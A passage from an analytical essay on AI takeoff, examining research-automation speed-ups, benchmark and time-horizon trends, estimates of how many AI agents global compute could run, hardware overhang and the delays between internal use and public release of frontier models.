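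Staff estimates have a similar problem. The fourfold figure comes from a poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, who had to guess how much they would have produced without AI. Even if they guessed right, total research effort would rise by less than fourfold, because research also needs computing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour has that weight and σ is 1, making researchers four times as productive raises total research effort only about 1.6-fold.

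A large speed-up doesn't necessarily keep growing. If AI made research four times as fast and later models added nothing to that, progress would be faster but wouldn't keep speeding up. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* quotes OpenAI's risk threshold for AI self-improvement, which is also based on how much AI helps. A model reaches the "High" level if its effect is like giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024.

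To measure the speed of software progress directly, researchers have to separate the effect of better methods from that of more computing. Companies have disclosed little about how much computing they have used to train models since 2024, and Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on what share of research spending goes on running AI systems as researchers. For all stages of model development together, they list estimates of a 3.5-fold and a tenfold gain in efficiency each year, or about 1.8 and 3.3 doublings. Because these estimates are so far apart, software progress could have nearly doubled in speed without public data clearly showing it.

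## Whether AI capabilities rise smoothly or in jumps

Outsiders see little of the research inside AI companies, but they can test the models the companies release. These tests provide evidence about Christiano's argument that a slightly worse AI comes before each better one. If he is right, each new leading model should perform fairly close to the earlier trend.

### Many tests on one scale

Scores on a single test are a poor guide to whether progress is smooth. They stay near zero while the test is too hard, climb quickly and then level off near 100%, even if models improve at a constant rate. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by combining many tests of different difficulty. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who took different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

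expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a* × (*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability and *D* is the test's difficulty. The slope, *a*, determines how sharply scores rise as capability approaches difficulty. A model should score 50% on a test whose difficulty equals its capability. Epoch estimates all three numbers from test scores alone, not release dates, so the method doesn't force the trend to be smooth over time. Epoch sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) gets 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) gets 150.

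In September 2026, Epoch reported that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, beating the record held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by five points, or about four months of progress at the earlier rate. Extending the trend from GPT-5 gives about 167.5 for November 2026, which would put Fable 5.2 between five and six months ahead of the trend. About a week later, Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Fable 5.2, so the gain didn't leave one company far in front.

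The lead is also small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gave GPT-6 Astra 166, three points less than Epoch's later figure. Epoch refits the index as new results come in, which may explain the difference. Lee also gave the model separate scores of 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. An index that averages over fields can look smoother than progress in any one of them.

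*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* raises the more basic objection that test scores can rank models but can't show how much better one is than another. The step from 169 to 174 might matter far more or far less than the step from 130 to 135. The index is therefore good evidence that no recent model has scored far above its rivals on existing tests, but it can't establish that each year brought an equal gain in useful ability.

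### Time horizons

METR measures progress in a unit that is easier to interpret: the time a task takes a skilled person. It pays skilled people to do a set of software tasks and times them. An AI agent then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts that the agent will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that the horizon measures task difficulty. An agent with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person would.

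In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), GPT-4 has a time horizon of about four minutes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet one hour and Claude Opus 4.5 just over five hours. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues then tested public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers and found horizons of up to 27 hours. They estimated that horizons double about every 3.6 months.

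Doubling every 3.6 months means growing tenfold in a year. If that trend continued without a jump, the horizon would rise from 27 hours, or a few days' work, to 270 hours after one year (nearly seven 40-hour weeks) and 2,700 hours after two (well over a working year).

### A steeper trend or a break

From 2019 to 2025, time horizons doubled about every seven months, or a little more than threefold a year. The change to a 3.6-month doubling time is large, but it is a steeper trend rather than a jump. The table starts with an AI that has a one-hour horizon and compares three cases: the old trend continues, the trend becomes steeper, or a breakthrough makes the horizon eight times as long overnight and the old trend then resumes.

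| Time since the change | Old trend | Steeper trend | Eightfold jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 hour | 1 hour | 8 hours |
| 1 month | 1.1 hours | 1.2 hours | 8.8 hours |
| 1 year | 3.3 hours | 10 hours | 26 hours |
| 2 years | 11 hours | 102 hours | 86 hours |

The steeper trend is barely noticeable after a month, but it overtakes the jump within two years. People can see this happening only if they keep measuring and don't assume that the old rate still applies. The jump brings 21 months' worth of progress before anyone can react.

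The horizon data look more like the steeper trend. In January 2026, METR estimated a doubling time of 131 days using models since 2023, and 89 days using models since 2024. The November estimate falls between these at about 110 days, although METR had changed the tasks. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* attributed the faster pace partly to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by attempting problems and getting feedback. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training took up a sizeable share of computing. The November estimate still equals tenfold growth a year.

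Greenblatt had thought that large increases in reinforcement learning might produce an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he instead found that progress was perhaps 50% faster than its historical rate, with no very large jumps.

The evidence from inside Anthropic is harder to interpret. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises a METR investigation which found that the company's capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's work on AI research probably caused most of the increase. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

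Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could see a one-off jump at Claude Mythos, followed by progress at the old rate. Unreleased models kept improving faster than the old trend, which doesn't fit that pattern. The forum user dprkay (2026) replotted the data in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos fits quite well if progress after it was also 1.63 times as fast as before. So there may have been both a jump and an acceleration, but a dozen or so data points aren't enough to separate the two effects clearly.

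The acceleration may not extend to every kind of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. Epoch found no acceleration on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, but it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

### Why a jump is hard to measure

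How large a jump Claude Opus 4.6 made depends on the trend it is compared with. In January 2026, when Opus 4.5 held the record time horizon of about five hours, Ajeya Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. By early March, METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. That gain equals almost nine months of progress at the seven-month doubling time, but only about four and a half at the 3.6-month one. Cotra (2026) points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the estimate's 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The true gain could have been almost nothing, or more than a year's progress even at the faster rate.

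The interval was so wide because METR had few tasks that were hard enough. Its January set included 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured how long people took on only five of them. The other times were estimates. Longer tasks would help, but *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than $1 million.

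The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, and found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. Moving from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. In the first range, a modest improvement in a model could look like a jump.

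*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tests how much the trend depends on errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error could move individual models' horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Time horizons are therefore better evidence about the slope of the trend than about whether a particular model jumped above it.

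Time-horizon results are also mainly evidence about tasks with clear answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests of judgement from the November update. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolated horizons with figures for real work inside two AI companies. At 80% reliability, the extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. AI can improve quickly on tidy software tasks while being much less capable at ordinary work.

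### Small gains that cross a threshold

AI can also become useful suddenly without a jump in ability. Suppose a task has 50 steps, any mistake ruins it, and mistakes happen independently. If the chance of getting each step right is *p*, the chance of finishing the task is *p*⁵⁰.

| Reliability per step | Chance of finishing 50 steps | Steps it can finish half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 8% | 14 |
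| 98% | 36% | 34 |
| 99% | 61% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 95% | 693 |

Raising the success rate per step by four percentage points, from 95% to 99%, takes the agent from failing almost every time to succeeding more often than not. The right-hand column shows that halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task the agent can manage. If AI kept halving its error rate at regular intervals, we would therefore expect time horizons to rise exponentially.

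Success rates on short tasks change much less. On a three-step task, improving per-step reliability from 98% to 99% raises the success rate only from 94% to 97%. This is consistent with Mowshowitz's verdict in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) that the model is no better than Claude Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes, but worth using for long, complex or difficult tasks.

Real failures, however, tend to cluster on particular tasks rather than occur independently. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Consistent failure suggests that the agent lacks a necessary skill, and a new model with that skill might start to succeed at many such tasks at once. Agents can also check their own work. An agent that is 98% reliable per step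 but catches and fixes half its mistakes does as well as one that is 99% reliable.

### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can finish whole freelance jobs. It uses 240 projects in areas such as architecture, video, game development and data analysis, most of them from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Each agent gets the client's brief and files. Human judges compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent does at least as well as the professional.

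In October 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%. The judges found poor quality in 46% of the agents' work, missing or incomplete parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%. Yet when judges compared agents directly, newer models generally did better than older ones. The automation rate barely reflected this progress because an almost acceptable video still counts as a failure.

By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had raised the record to 16.1%, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). Part of the gain came from a better setup: a second agent inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for correction. Fable 5 also had a budget of up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models. In November, Anthropic reported about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort.

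The score nearly doubled in the last step from one leading model to the next, which is about the size of step the ECI formula predicts. On a test with the same slope as ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, a gain of five ECI points lifts a score from 21% to about 43%. On WeirdML, which has a much gentler slope, the same gain lifts it only to about 28%. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists the Remote Labor Index among the tests that go into the ECI, so the index's scores and the ECI aren't fully independent. Even so, the five-point gain could explain the result without a larger jump in ability.

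The longer record is also fairly smooth when measured by the odds of success. In the formula, each extra point of capability multiplies these odds by a constant factor. The best agent's odds were 1 to 39 in October 2025, about 1 to 5 in July 2026 and 1 to 1.4 in November. They doubled roughly every two to three months in both periods, although changes in setup make the comparison approximate.

The effect on freelancers and clients is still abrupt. A client who tries an agent that completes 2.5% of jobs will probably give up on it, while one who tries it when it completes 41% may start sending it every job and pay people only for the jobs it fails. Only someone who had been tracking the failures as well as the successes could have used the smooth underlying trend to anticipate this change.

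### Jumps in earlier technologies

AI has a short history, so the research group AI Impacts looked for jumps in other technologies, measuring each jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equaled. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that the group examined 37 technological trends and found ten events that each clearly added more than a century of progress. One was the first nuclear weapons, which released vastly more energy per kilogram than any earlier explosive. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) lists 53 more events that were smaller or less certain.

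Ten events in 37 trends is probably far above the typical rate of large jumps, because the researchers deliberately looked for technologies that seemed discontinuous (AI Impacts, 2019). *A prior for technological discontinuities* looked at a different set of 50 technologies and estimated that about four would have a jump that was both large and robust by AI Impacts' standards. Even this 8% may be too high, according to the post. The figure also covers a technology's whole history, so the chance of such a jump in any particular few years should be lower.

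These studies show that very large jumps are uncommon but do happen. They are less informative about the jumps that would matter for AI, because AI improves too quickly for a century of progress to be a useful standard. At 14 points a year, a century of progress on the ECI would be 1,400 points, whereas the whole rise from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Fable 5.2 is 44. A sudden gain of 28 points would put a model only two years ahead of the trend by AI Impacts' measure, but it would be a bigger improvement than AI made between GPT-5 and Fable 5.2, and could disrupt whole industries.

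### How large a jump the record supports

The best-measured recent jump, Fable 5.2's, was worth about four to six months of progress. Opus 4.6's longer time horizon may have been a similar gain, though the measurement is much less certain. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants either Opus 4.6 or the later Fable 5 and asked them to speed up a program for refining AI models. With Fable 5, people needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with Opus 4.6. That is a substantial gain on one task, but it is much smaller than the speed-up from an AI that could replace the researchers.

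The public record therefore supports jumps worth several months of progress, and perhaps a doubling of the pace, but not a jump worth several years. It all comes from a period when people still directed AI research, so it can't rule out larger jumps once AI takes over that work. But a hard takeoff wouldn't require a jump, because smooth progress can also be very fast.

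## How many AI workers the world's data centres could run

A new model can only start work on chips that are already installed, whether AI improves in jumps or along a steep curve. Cloud computing makes deployment quick, because operators can usually copy a new model onto the chips that ran the old one. For example, Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has a trillion parameters, which take up about 500 gigabytes in the compact form that Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) assumes. A connection carrying 10 gigabytes a second could copy them to another machine in under a minute. The operator also has to test the new version and switch customers over, but a company in a hurry could do this within hours.

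New hardware takes much longer. According to Epoch AI, AI chips in 2025 shipped about 16 weeks after their processors were made. The cloud company CoreWeave then needed about three months to install new hardware, though it had cut this to weeks by late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Chips ordered on the day of a breakthrough would therefore come into use four to seven months later, if the factories had room for the order. Building new factories and power plants takes years.

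In a takeoff of less than a year, the number of AI workers would depend mainly on the chips already installed or on order, and on how efficiently software used them.

### Epoch's count of future agents

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated how many agents could run at once on the AI chips produced from 2025 through 2027. They count one agent as one continuously running session of a model like those behind Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. The calculation has three steps:

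1. Project shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory packed next to the processor in an AI chip. Li and Bye start here because the supply of this memory limits how many AI chips factories can make.
2. Work out how many chips that memory could equip, counting them all as GB300s, a recent Nvidia model.
3. Multiply by the number of agents that one GB300 can run at the same time.

Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the world's data centres could run 33 to 171 million agents at once using today's best models. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper open-weight model, the figure is about 1.9 billion. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes nearly 2 billion as the upper bound. Li and Bye warn that slow data-centre construction could delay the use of some of the chips counted in these estimates.

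Most of the difference between these results comes from the number of agents per chip. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a separate benchmark that replays the work of real coding agents and counts how many a system can serve at an acceptable speed. A GB300 served 57.5 agents at once, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*. At that rate, 1.9 billion agents would need about 33 million chips. Spread over the same 33 million chips, the estimates for the best models work out to only about one to five agents per chip. These are rough back-calculations, but they imply that each copy of a top model needs far more hardware.

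The amount of text an agent works from matters just as much. Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. To write each new token, a chip has to reread its stored data on everything the agent has read so far in the task, so each token takes more of the chip's time in longer tasks. Epoch AI estimated how many tokens a second the Nvidia chips of the GB300's generation, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing, could write at the end of 2025 if they all ran Kimi K2.6. The last column divides the result by 35 tokens a second, roughly the slowest speed that Epoch thought users would accept.

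| Tokens read for every 1,000 written | Tokens written per second | Agents at 35 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 570 million |
| 25,000 (typical for coding agents) | 6 billion | 170 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 14 million |

The same chips running the same model could therefore support 14 million agents or 40 times as many, depending on what the agents are assumed to be doing.

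### From agents to workers

An agent that runs all 168 hours of the week works as many hours as about 4.2 full-time employees, who each work about 40. At that rate, 33 to 171 million agents work as many hours as about 140 to 720 million full-time employees, and 1.9 billion agents match the hours of about 8 billion. For comparison, Li and Bye cite an estimate of 100 million knowledge workers in the United States.

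The conversion treats an hour of an agent's time as equal to an hour of a person's, although agents often work much faster and the quality of their work varies. It also assumes that every agent has useful work at all hours, including nights and weekends. Commercial services keep spare capacity for busy periods, so some of their chips are always idle. If half the agents were idle at any moment, the range would fall to about 70 to 360 million workers.

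The agents' ability is a bigger problem. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee, according to its *Our latest work*. Extra agents can't make up for the tasks that AI still can't do. As AI learns to do more of those tasks, the same number of agents on the same chips will supply more useful labour.

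### Why other estimates differ so much

In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had enough hardware for about 7 million "digital workers". The 90% confidence interval ran from 400,000 to around 300 million. Epoch first estimated how many tokens OpenAI's GPT-5 could produce in a day, in two ways:

- **From the hardware:** OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips for running models, enough for roughly 10²⁵ calculations a day. Each token took GPT-5 about 100 to 600 billion calculations, so the chips could produce somewhere between 10 and 100 trillion tokens.
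- **From usage:** ChatGPT sent about 4 billion messages a day. Assuming 4,000 tokens each, plus a quarter as many again for business customers, that made 20 trillion.

Combining the two gave a median of 19 trillion tokens a day. Epoch then converted tokens into days of human work in two ways. People think at about 380 words a minute, or roughly 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which would make GPT-5 equal to 80 million workers. But on METR's software tasks, GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens to do what takes a person an hour, which would make it equal to 2.4 to 24 million workers. The 7 million figure blends both approaches.

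Epoch also compared OpenAI's chips with the human brain. If a brain does 10¹⁵ calculations a second, the chips have the computing power of only about 100,000 people. This comparison is a good reason to distrust older forecasts that converted computing power directly into minds, since GPT-5 could already do some tasks with far less computing than a brain would use.

*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a post on the personal blog 01.me, reaches a similar number for the whole world. It estimates that all AI chips together could support 6.8 million workers in early 2026, assuming that each worker generates 100 tokens a second for 40 hours a week and that half of all capacity is idle. Each worker would then generate about 2.9 million tokens per working day, 12 times Epoch's thinking-speed figure, which helps explain why the total is so low.

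*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) provides the hardware projections behind *AI 2027*. They cover only the AI copies that a leading company would use to automate its own research. Dean estimated the number of copies from chips' memory bandwidth, because running an agent usually depends more on how fast a chip can read its memory than on how fast it can calculate.

Dean imagined a large chip, designed with AI's help, that had 17.8 terabytes of memory and could read 720 terabytes a second. A model with 10 trillion parameters would take up 5 terabytes. After a reserve, 11 terabytes would remain for the agents' stored notes, enough for about 440 agents. The chip would have to read 16 terabytes to write one token for every agent, so each agent could write 45 tokens a second. A thousand of these chips could run 440,000 agents at that speed. Spreading each copy of the model over ten chips and serving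 only ten agents from it would let each agent write 1,350 tokens a second, but the thousand chips would then run just 1,000 agents, with about a fifteenth of the combined output.

A developer can therefore run many slow workers or fewer fast ones. Dean assumed a compromise, with 600,000 copies each running at 430 tokens a second in the last quarter of 2027, although the forecast's summary gives about a million copies.

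| Estimate | Hardware it covers | What counts as one worker | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | OpenAI's chips for running models | The tokens needed for a person's day of work | 7 million |
| 01.me | The world's AI chips, early 2026 | 100 tokens a second, 40 hours a week | 6.8 million |
| Dean | 6% of one company's computing, late 2027 | One copy at 430 tokens a second | 600,000 |
| Li and Bye | Chips produced from 2025 through 2027 | One session of a top model, running nonstop | 33–171 million |

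Much of the gap between Dean's figure and Li and Bye's disappears when both cover the same hardware. Dean expected the leading company to have 15% to 20% of the world's AI computing and to use 6% of that to run AI researchers, which is about 1% of the world total. If all the world's chips did the same work equally well, they would run about 60 million copies, well within Li and Bye's range. The agreement is partly coincidental, because Dean assumed specialised chips and much more efficient models than exist today.

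Dean gave 6% of the company's computing to running AI researchers, compared with 35% to research experiments, 22% to generating training data and 20% to training. Running more researchers would have left them too few chips to test their ideas. So even a company that cared only about speeding up AI research wouldn't use most of its chips to run AI workers. Figures for the whole world's capacity therefore greatly overstate how many researchers a takeoff would start with.

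### Whether any of this capacity is spare

The abrupt takeoff that Shulman and Sandberg described requires a large stock of hardware that nobody is using to its full value. To see whether such a stock exists, researchers count chips in H100-equivalents, meaning the number of Nvidia H100s with the same total computing power. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were running.

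According to Epoch AI, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used about 20% to 30% of the working total. Google and Meta owned about a third of the world's supply, but their leading AI laboratories probably used about half of that. So the five developers together probably used less than half of the total.

The rest of the chips were also in use. Some ran open-weight models or smaller AI companies' products, some ran systems that choose which advertisements and videos to show people, and others generated images or were used for biology and robotics. These chips form an overhang only in the sense that a developer with a much better model could pay their current users to give them up.

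AI developers can rent large amounts of computing power quickly. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent part of xAI's Colossus 2 data centre and all of Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and this concentration should make such deals easier to arrange. However, export rules may stop some developers from renting.

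OpenAI and Anthropic together had roughly 15% to 20% of the world's working chips, so renting all the rest through such deals would give them only five to seven times as much computing as before. They may also have made much of that gain before any takeoff. In an illustration from Epoch AI, the two companies start with 20% of the world's computing and quadruple theirs each year while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five.

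Prices suggest that very little hardware is idle now. The cost of renting AI chips rose about 30% in early 2026. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes how H100 rental prices had been falling as the chips aged, which is normal for computer hardware, but then began to climb steeply. Owners couldn't have charged more for older chips if those chips had been standing unused. Anthropic also cut its customers' usage limits at peak hours.

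Demand appears to be growing faster than supply. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size was growing about 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens people used was growing about tenfold. Epoch put potential demand at between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. The world's AI chips could supply 20 billion a second for short requests, at least five times the potential demand. If both growth rates continued, demand would use up a fivefold margin in about 18 months. For the longest requests, the chips could supply only 500 million a second, so capacity may already have been too small.

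These demand figures are shaky because Epoch assumed that every software engineer who used AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Apple or Meta. Smaller models can also take over work that needs a large one today, which frees up chips. Still, given these figures and the rental prices, large numbers of chips are unlikely to be idle if a breakthrough comes in late 2026.

### What a sudden gain in efficiency would do

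Even when chips are already busy, more efficient software can suddenly increase the number of AI workers they run. Suppose a new method lets each chip run ten times as many agents of the same ability. The table applies this gain to Li and Bye's range, first if the method spreads to a fifth of the chips (roughly OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined share), then if it spreads to all of them.

| Chips that use the new method | Agents at once | Equivalent full-time workers |
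|---|---|---|
| None | 33–171 million | 140–720 million |
| One-fifth | 92–480 million | 390 million–2 billion |
| All | 330 million–1.7 billion | 1.4–7.2 billion |

Even in the middle row, the two companies alone would have ten times as many agents as before, and they could get them without installing a single chip. How long growth in hardware or in efficiency would take to produce the same tenfold increase depends on which trend one uses:

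| Measure | Growth per year | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Total AI computing since 2022 | 3.3-fold | 23 months |
| Computing sold per quarter since 2024 | 2.5-fold | 30 months |
| Capacity for agent work, latest year | 4.6-fold | 18 months |
| Performance per dollar since 2023 | 13-fold | 11 months |

The estimate of total computing comes from Epoch AI, whose newer analysis of quarterly chip sales suggests that growth is slowing. Sales grew about sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy chips after ChatGPT's release, but only about 2.5-fold a year after that. If sales keep growing at that pace, growth in the total will eventually slow to about 2.5-fold a year.

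Capacity to run AI agents has grown faster than raw computing power. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares that growth with a 2.6-fold rise in raw computing power. Running agents also depends on memory and on the connections between chips, both of which have improved quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the total speed at which newly shipped AI chips can read their memory has been growing 4.0- to 4.5-fold a year. In the Artificial Analysis benchmark, a GB300 served about 41 times as many agents as the older H200, although chips of its generation are only about 2.5 times as fast at basic calculations, according to Dean's figures.

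The price trend is the steepest. Epoch AI found that the cost of reaching a given score on tests of mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen by about 47% a quarter. At that rate, a sudden tenfold gain in efficiency would put the world about 11 months ahead of the trend.

The 13-fold figure is for a fixed level of performance, but buyers move to better models. Second Thoughts quotes the writer Anton Leicht's point that efficiency gains will make today's best abilities cheap next year, but not those of next year's best model. If developers use each gain to run bigger models or let models reason for longer, the number of top-level agents grows much more slowly than one would expect from prices.

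A tenfold saving in calculations may not allow ten times as many agents to run. In an idealised version of Epoch's model, a rack of 72 chips serves a batch of 1,000 short requests at once. The batch needs about 1.5 seconds of calculation and 1.4 seconds of reading from memory. The rack does both at the same time, so the batch takes about 1.5 seconds. If a new method cuts the calculation to 0.15 seconds, the batch still takes 1.4 seconds, because the rack has to read as much from memory as before. Larger batches would help, but the rack could still handle only about three times as many requests as it did originally. To run ten times as many agents, the method would have to reduce memory use as well.

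### Memory, power and money

Over several years, the growth of AI labour depends on how much new hardware companies can make and pay for. In 2025, the four largest AI chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used more than 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging capacity, which is needed to join the memory to the processor. They used only about 12% of advanced processor production, according to Epoch AI. Chip factories could make many more AI processors by making fewer for phones and computers. Memory and packaging plants have little other production to divert, so they would have to expand to supply more AI chips.

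Packaging capacity has grown quickly, from about 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 two years later, according to Epoch's figures. (A wafer is the disc of silicon on which factories make many chips at once.) But AI is also taking up ordinary memory. Second Thoughts cites an analyst's forecast that AI will use most of the world's main computer memory in 2026 and 69% in 2027, and notes that the shortage has already raised the price of laptops and phones. Dean expected processor production to become a limit after 2027, slowing growth in the number of AI chips from about 65% a year to about 25%.

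AI computing draws tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York State, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The 33 million chips in the estimate above would draw roughly 30 gigawatts if the benchmark's figure for agents per megawatt held everywhere, or over 50 gigawatts if each chip drew the 1.7 kilowatts that Dean gives for a slightly older Nvidia model. Amazon's data centre for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and cost about $35 billion. Housing them all would take between 28 and 51 sites like it and cost about $1 trillion to $1.8 trillion in total.

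Builders can move fast when they have land, power and chips. Colossus 1 went from 100,000 H100-equivalents to 200,000 in less than six months, and the size of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. So construction would slow a takeoff lasting weeks far more than one lasting three years.

Money may run short first. Epoch AI expected spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. In June 2026, capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations within months, so further growth would depend on borrowing, investors or savings. Once the leading developers have taken over most existing chips, quadrupling their computing each year would require the industry to more than double its spending annually.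 From $1 trillion in 2027, spending would have to reach at least $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

The investment also has to earn a return. If only a fifth of the computing in Li and Bye's main estimate served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. Even if the leading developers' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Prices will probably fall, or some of the chips will lack customers. If companies overbuild, the hardware overhang could return, because a developer that made a breakthrough during a glut could rent millions of idle chips cheaply and start using them within days.

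## How long a new capability stays with its developer

A company can run a better model on thousands of chips within hours of training it, but nobody else can use the model until the company gives them access. In 2026, giving access often took weeks or months, and the US government twice extended the delay. During the delay, outsiders can't buy the model's work or use it in factories, though the model may already be speeding up the company's own research.

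### From the first internal users to the public

Developers first use and test a leading model internally, sometimes release it to chosen partners, and then release it generally. Anthropic has published unusually exact dates for Claude Mythos Preview. Internal use began on February 24, 2026, according to the model's system card, a report on its abilities and risks. Early signs in training suggested that the model would be very capable, so for the first time the company spent 24 hours checking an early version's behaviour before staff could use it widely.

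Six weeks later, on April 7, Anthropic announced the model but didn't put it on general sale, mainly because it could find and exploit unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Nearly 50 partners joined Project Glasswing, which opened the model to organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic invited about 150 more in June, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*.

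The public got a successor to Mythos Preview on June 9. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes two versions of the new model, Mythos 5 for trusted partners and Fable 5 for everyone. Fable 5 has classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect requests about subjects such as hacking and biology and pass them to a weaker model. Ordinary customers could therefore use most of the new model's abilities 15 weeks after Anthropic's staff started using Mythos Preview, but for hacking they got roughly what Claude Opus 4.8 already offered. The delay before the public gets an ability can differ greatly from one ability to another, even when the model has a single release date.

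The limited stage was shorter for OpenAI's GPT-5.6. OpenAI showed the model to US officials in advance and, at their request, first released it on June 26 to a small group of partners. Quartz (2026) reported that there were 20 partners and that the government was approving them one by one. OpenAI made the model generally available on July 9, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

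| Model | From | To | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Internal use, February 24 | Chosen partners, April 7 | 6 weeks |
| Claude Mythos Preview, then Fable 5 | Chosen partners, April 7 | General release of Fable 5, June 9 | 9 weeks |
| GPT-5.6 | Chosen partners, June 26 | General release, July 9 | 13 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | First published results, August 1 | General release, early September | About 5 weeks |

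The OpenAI rows understate how long the company had each capability, because they start when outsiders first saw something. OpenAI spent several weeks attacking GPT-5.6's safeguards before the partners got the model.

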